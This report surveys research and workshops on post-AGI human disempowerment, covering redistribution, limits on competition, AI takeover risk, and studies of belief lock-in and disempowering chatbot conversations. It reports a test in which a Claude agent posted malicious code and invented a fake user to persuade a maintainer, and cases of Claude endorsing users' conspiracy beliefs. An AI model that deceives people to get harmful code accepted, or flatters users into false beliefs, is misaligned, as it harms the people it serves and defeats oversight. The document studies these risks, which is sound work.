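Property rights don't help people who own no property. Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone a basic income, but Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust pointed out at the December 2025 workshop that a global version would be enormously expensive. Paying $10,000 a year to 8.2 billion people would cost $82 trillion a year, about 70 per cent of the roughly $117 trillion worth of goods and services the world produced in 2025.

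A commenter on one organiser's workshop notes replied that AI would create so much wealth that even 1 per cent of the AI companies would pay for a good life for everyone. If that means 1 per cent of their income, covering the $82 trillion would require them to earn $8,200 trillion a year, about 70 times what the world produces now. The world economy would take about 144 years to grow that large at 3 per cent a year, but only 16 at 30 per cent. The commenter also expected prices to fall, with physical labour perhaps ten times cheaper and mental labour a thousand times cheaper, so a much smaller payment might be enough.

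The organiser accepted that growth could eventually cover the cost, but timing may be the harder problem. Governments would have to set up the scheme either before the money exists or afterwards, when the people who need it have little leverage.

The economist Anton Korinek argued at the same workshop that people should talk about relative prices instead of "lower costs". Suppose someone spends half her income on housing and food, and the other half on services that AI could provide. The services become free, but AI companies compete for the land and energy used to provide housing and food, and the price of both triples. She now needs one and a half times her old income to live as she did before. A basic income would therefore have to keep up with the price of resources that AI also uses.

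Kulveit and colleagues raise a political objection, which they call shifting the burden. If a government pays its citizens out of AI profits, they lose their economic power over the government and become subject to its economic power instead. Redistribution may repair the economy, but it makes everyone depend on the state just as the state needs them less. They see the same problem outside the economy. A state that protects people from harmful AI culture has to decide what counts as harmful, and giving voters more direct power leaves the state more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions.

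Evidence from oil suggests that established democracies might handle this dependence well. A government could also give people shares in AI companies instead of a monthly payment. Shares would be politically harder to take away, but people would still depend on the state to recognise their ownership and to make the companies pay dividends.

### Limits on competition

All of these arrangements are in danger if ruthless competitors can outgrow everyone else. Carlsmith proposes stopping anyone from creating power maximisers, or at least stopping them from growing strong enough to matter. Broader restrictions could cover space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military build-up. Some authority would have to enforce these limits, or the major powers would have to agree on them and check that everyone complied.

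Carlsmith compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that people who call for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and could instead get a tyranny or an incompetent bureaucracy. Guilds and monopolies have often protected themselves by crushing newcomers. Even a well-meaning authority could end growth, learning and experiment. It would also have to survive internal conflicts and keep its values from drifting, possibly for a very long time.

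How much restriction is worth the risk depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack. One commenter on the published talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. On that estimate, leaving power maximisers alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value on average, so a world government with a greater than one-in-five chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would be worse. An audience member asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the restrained civilisation would lose, but he suspects that life is too rare for such a meeting.

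Some participants at the December workshop hoped that thinking about these problems would persuade people to halt the development of AGI. A pause is attractive because governments and companies would still need people, so human influence would not need a new source.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss milder limits, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting AI ownership of assets, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Every limit requires people to give up something valuable, and the more they give up, the more they gain by getting around it. If only some countries accept the limits, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. A complete pause would require giving up the most, so the pressure to get around it would be greatest. An agreement might hold more easily between two leading states than among many, for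 the reasons Patell gave, but only if each could detect cheating by the other.

### Care from more powerful minds

Some commenters doubt that any balance of power can last and would prefer to live under a single benevolent superintelligence. AI researcher Richard Ngo also accepts great inequality but doesn't assume a single ruler. At the July 2025 workshop, he argued that future beings will differ enormously in intelligence and power, and that people should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations like those between parents and children.

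Evolution explains much of why parents care for their children, since those who neglected their offspring left fewer descendants. Relatives and courts can intervene when parents fail, and children grow up and may one day look after their parents. An AI would have no such evolutionary history, there might be nobody strong enough to intervene, and people would never catch up with it. Developers would have to build in care for people, and that care would have to last despite competition and the AI's changes to itself.

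An audience member asked how to get love and care started. According to Schaeffer, Ngo replied that an earlier version of his idea had described an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted. He said he was now trying to reconcile the idea with modern egalitarianism and that much work remained.

One point in favour of Ngo's proposal is that looking after people may cost a roughly fixed amount while the economy keeps growing. In an economy 70 times the size of today's, giving everyone $10,000 a year would take about 1 per cent of output, and that share would keep shrinking. AIs that cared for people would then be at very little disadvantage against ruthless ones, unless people occupied land or used energy that had become extremely valuable.

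Whether people would have any influence is less clear. A commenter on Kulveit's essay compared a good future to the lives of pets, which often live well but depend on owners who decide where they live, whether they breed and sometimes when they die. Ngo's model would preserve human influence only if the stronger minds let people make more and more decisions, much as good parents do with their children.

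### Institutions, training data and defensive technology

Several speakers in July proposed more limited measures. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation wants to upgrade democratic institutions to cope with the pressures of AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, his suggestions include AI delegates for citizens and new ways for large groups to coordinate. Faster and better-informed democracy might help voters act while they still have leverage, but it would not by itself ensure that a government had a reason to obey the result if it no longer needed them.

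Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with high-quality examples of AIs acting on good values. Language models learn from online text, so later models might pick up this behaviour by default. The effect could reinforce itself if well-behaved models wrote much of the next generation's training text. But other people can publish bad examples, and developers choose what to train on. Later training that rewards profit or power could also undo the good behaviour.

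Beatrice Erkers of the organisation Existential Hope described two scenarios for the near future. In one, countries and companies agree to limit AGI that acts on its own and develop AI as a tool that people direct. Autonomous AIs would often be faster and cheaper, so countries and companies would have an incentive to break this agreement, as they would with a pause. The other scenario, called "d/acc", relies on decentralised development, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people without concentrating power. It needs no central authority, but it fails if attack turns out to be much easier than defence.

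Kulveit and colleagues group the possible remedies into four kinds:

- **Measuring human influence.** Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AIs make, and how much popular culture people still create.
- **Preventing excessive AI influence.** This covers the oversight rules, ownership limits and taxes discussed above, along with social norms against overly autonomous AI.
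- **Strengthening human influence.** Besides AI delegates and better democratic processes, they suggest better forecasting tools and a requirement that people be able to understand laws and other AI-written material.
- **Aligning whole systems.** Researchers would study how to keep an entire society of people, AIs and institutions serving human values, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment".

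Measurement could show whether the other remedies are working, but nobody yet knows at what point a loss of influence becomes hard to reverse. The fourth remedy is so far a research programme, and the paper says that no one has a concrete, plausible plan.

| Arrangement | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Property with AI representatives | Enforced property rights, faithful AIs, owners who save | Many people own little, and companies and states can afford stronger AIs |
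| Bargaining through AI agents | Fair initial rights and a state that enforces contracts | The state can break its promises |
| Redistribution | Rapid growth and a government that keeps paying | People depend on a state that may not need them |
| Banning power maximisers | Lasting, effective enforcement | The enforcer may become a tyrant or stop all progress |
| Pausing AGI or allowing only tool AI | An agreement that every major power keeps | The reward for cheating grows |
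| "Healthy asymmetric" relations | Lasting care built into stronger minds | People can do little if the care fades |
| Upgraded democracy | Governments that still obey voters | Voters may lose the means to enforce their decisions |
| Good examples in training data | Models that keep what they learn from the examples | Later training or competition can undo it |
| Decentralised defence | Protection that stays cheaper than attack | A new weapon could reverse the advantage |

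## What the workshops produced and how they were received

Many of the people behind these proposals spoke at three workshops between July 2025 and May 2026. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit held the first on 14 July 2025, alongside the machine learning conference ICML in Vancouver. Their call, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed five questions:

- If every person had an AI aligned to them, would that be enough to solve global coordination problems?
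- Will agents tend to operate at ever larger scales, at several scales at once, or in some other way?
- Could civilisation settle into any of several very different lasting states?
- Do Malthusian conditions, in which growth uses up every surplus, necessarily make it hard to preserve uncompetitive values?
- What evidence could show which path the world is on?

The call described these as empirical questions, although researchers can so far observe only small-scale versions of most of them.

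The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the event, lists thirteen recorded talks. Carlsmith had 29 minutes, Ngo 23 and MacInnes 13, and the other ten speakers had five to eight minutes each. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities strengthen states and which strengthen citizens. According to Schaeffer, Barez's list of politically dangerous features included decisions made without a human and speeds too fast for democratic oversight. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued that companies could serve as laboratories for alignment, since they too need constraints to keep them working for the public good. An audience member suggested studying how companies drift away from their shareholders' interests and how people have tried to stop it.

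The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, during the NeurIPS conference. Maria Kostylew and Stephen Casper, who had spoken in July about the risks of powerful models that anyone can download, joined the organisers. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked how societies could redistribute economic power in a politically stable way, what would happen to culture once AI companions and art became more compelling than human ones, and how people could stay involved in government when machines did the work better.

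The third workshop took place in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announced themes were political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change. Most of the questions for the December workshop had concerned AI as a replacement for human workers, artists and officials. The May questions also covered how AIs might act as independent economic agents, how they would think about themselves, and whether very different minds would converge on some notion of goodness. The series began with the assumption that AI would be obedient. The May agenda went beyond that assumption, because an AI that trades on its own account is not simply doing what its owner asks.

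The programme included Samuel Hammond on "Post-AGI Statecraft", Sean Lavelle on "AGI and Military Strategic Instability" and Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery". The organisers don't seem to have announced a fourth workshop or released recordings or summaries of the talks, and the titles alone don't show what the speakers argued. But Andrew Critch, who spoke on "Schelling Goodness", had written an essay on the idea, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. It describes a hypothetical game in which players try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out what a very diverse population of intelligent beings would agree on.

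### Verdicts and criticism

After the first workshop, Duvenaud thought nobody had described an especially plausible future in which human interests still matter. He had hoped the event would make more people realise that there is no plan, but in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* he feared that it would instead make experts seem to be "calmly handling the situation". Still, he didn't think a conference about whether to panic would achieve much or attract much attention. He also wished he had pushed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones, and suspected that experts speculate too little because it looks amateurish.

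After the December workshop, Douglas wrote that nobody had good answers yet, but that participants were beginning to converge on useful perspectives and approaches. He also noticed that people mostly became less pessimistic when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more pessimistic when they thought about it themselves. He wasn't sure why, and wondered about selection effects. If he was right, the workshop reassured people in roughly the way Duvenaud had feared.

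One attendee replied that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of economics and politics after AGI. The attendee thought this was mostly because it is nobody's job to think about these questions, and only partly because they are difficult. The complaint seems fair, since the most precise economic results in this debate, Korinek and Suh's on wages, came out before the series began.

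Schaeffer was blunter about MacInnes's talk in July, writing that he couldn't tell whether it was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". His notes suggest why. Few people would dispute the argument's two starting claims, that a society's institutions affect its people's wellbeing and that they affect its ability to compete, or the conclusion that technology *can* therefore favour harsher states. A claim that it usually does would be much more interesting, but would need evidence about how strongly competition selects among institutions and how often it favours the harsh ones.

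Interest has nevertheless spread beyond the workshops. In October 2026, CBS News covered gradual disempowerment for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, planned a separate event on positive futures, *After AGI*, alongside the 2026 ICML conference in Seoul.

### The dispute over alignment

In December, Douglas described a split between people who think alignment is easy and want to solve the remaining problems, and people who think it is hard and want AGI halted. He called them strange bedfellows, but both groups can use the same argument. If people would lose influence even with obedient AI, the first group has more problems to solve and the second has another reason to want a halt. The May programme included the second group's position, listing a talk on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI" by David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual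 Disempowerment*.

A commenter on Douglas's notes thought both groups were worrying about too many things. Once superintelligence exists, the commenter argued, all that matters is whether it is aligned, or at least follows the intentions of good people, because it will take care of everything else. One solution would therefore be to shorten the difficult period by moving quickly from AGI to superintelligence.

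Rule by a benevolent AI might settle whether people live well, but not whether they have any influence. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed developer at a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, but found that many people there regarded handing over control as one of the better outcomes.

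Rushing to superintelligence also makes sense only if alignment is likely to work. Paul Christiano, who was on the May programme with a talk called "A typical, reasonably-good future", gave reasons for doubt in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. He spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and direct what happens on Earth as humans do now. He said an individual trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

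One of Paul Christiano's examples came from a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software site, then invented a second user to persuade the project's human maintainer to accept it. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out a solution while they are improving one another.

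Christiano may not have changed his mind between May and November, since someone can describe a reasonably good future while thinking that a takeover is alarmingly likely. His warning still limits what the workshops can offer, because a takeover within three years would end human influence before most of their proposals could matter.

### Feedback between people and language models

The fifth question in the first call, about evidence, has led to some measurements. Tianyi Alex Qiu spoke at the July workshop about how language models might entrench their users' beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* with a mathematical model, a simulation and real conversations.

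In the mathematical model, an AI advises many users who are trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on the users' beliefs, but the users treat that estimate as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again each time it comes back to them.

Let N be the number of agents, including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Each unit of confidence the AI passes to its users comes back to it as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially and outweighs the new measurements, so the group becomes ever more confident of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product is a safe 0.25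 if both weights are 0.05, but 4 if both are 0.2. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, every run ended on a false value.

People tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users may not make lock-in inevitable. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces that could prevent it, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

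In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Each copy consulted an "authority" that was really summarising the group's own views. On every topic, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. Language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, so the simulation demonstrates how lock-in could happen rather than providing evidence that it does.

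The real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree and measured how far apart they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The timing was more suggestive, because the trend in diversity bent downwards all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates were associated with a loss of diversity in all six versions of the analysis, but the result was statistically significant in only two.

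Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. A new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. Even if beliefs became more uniform, people who agreed could still run their own governments and companies. The finding is most relevant to Kulveit's worry that an AI representative can't protect someone whose wishes AI has already shaped.

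### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Douglas and Duvenaud worked with two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, on *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). They looked at 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Since a conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

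A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily. In some of the conversations studied, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of an organised conspiracy. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people seemed to send word for word. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

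There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret something will never tell the chatbot.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, even within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain the increase, though a change in who leaves ratings might. Users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was below average where people had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but above average where they had come to believe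 something false.

The ratings are the part of the study most relevant to lasting arrangements, because companies competing for users have little reason to stop flattering them and telling them what to do if users like it. But ratings don't translate directly into training. Using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the researchers tested a model of the kind developers use to score replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

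The study measures something much narrower than influence over a civilisation. It covers one company's chatbot and can't track a person across conversations. Its definition also leaves out power over the wider world. Someone could see her situation clearly and act on her own values while having no say in how her country is run. The researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

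### Later papers on institutions

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to model the loss of human influence in institutions. Sahoo argues that AI systems competing for attention will push governments towards visible crises and away from slow, hidden problems. Emergencies then use up the money and expertise needed for long-term planning. As officials lose the ability to judge for themselves, they delegate more to AI, until they can no longer challenge its decisions or update the values built into it.

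In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls too far to recover within 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest decisions and reserving attention for important problems extends this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo therefore proposes intentional inefficiency, such as constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions. The simulations use no real-world data, so the timing reflects their assumptions.

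*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) suggests a stricter test. It treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and argues that delegation alone doesn't make disempowerment permanent, since people might still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it. Each step from handing over authority to losing any way back needs its own evidence. Sahoo's model assumes a threshold past which there is no way back, so it can't show whether real institutions have one.
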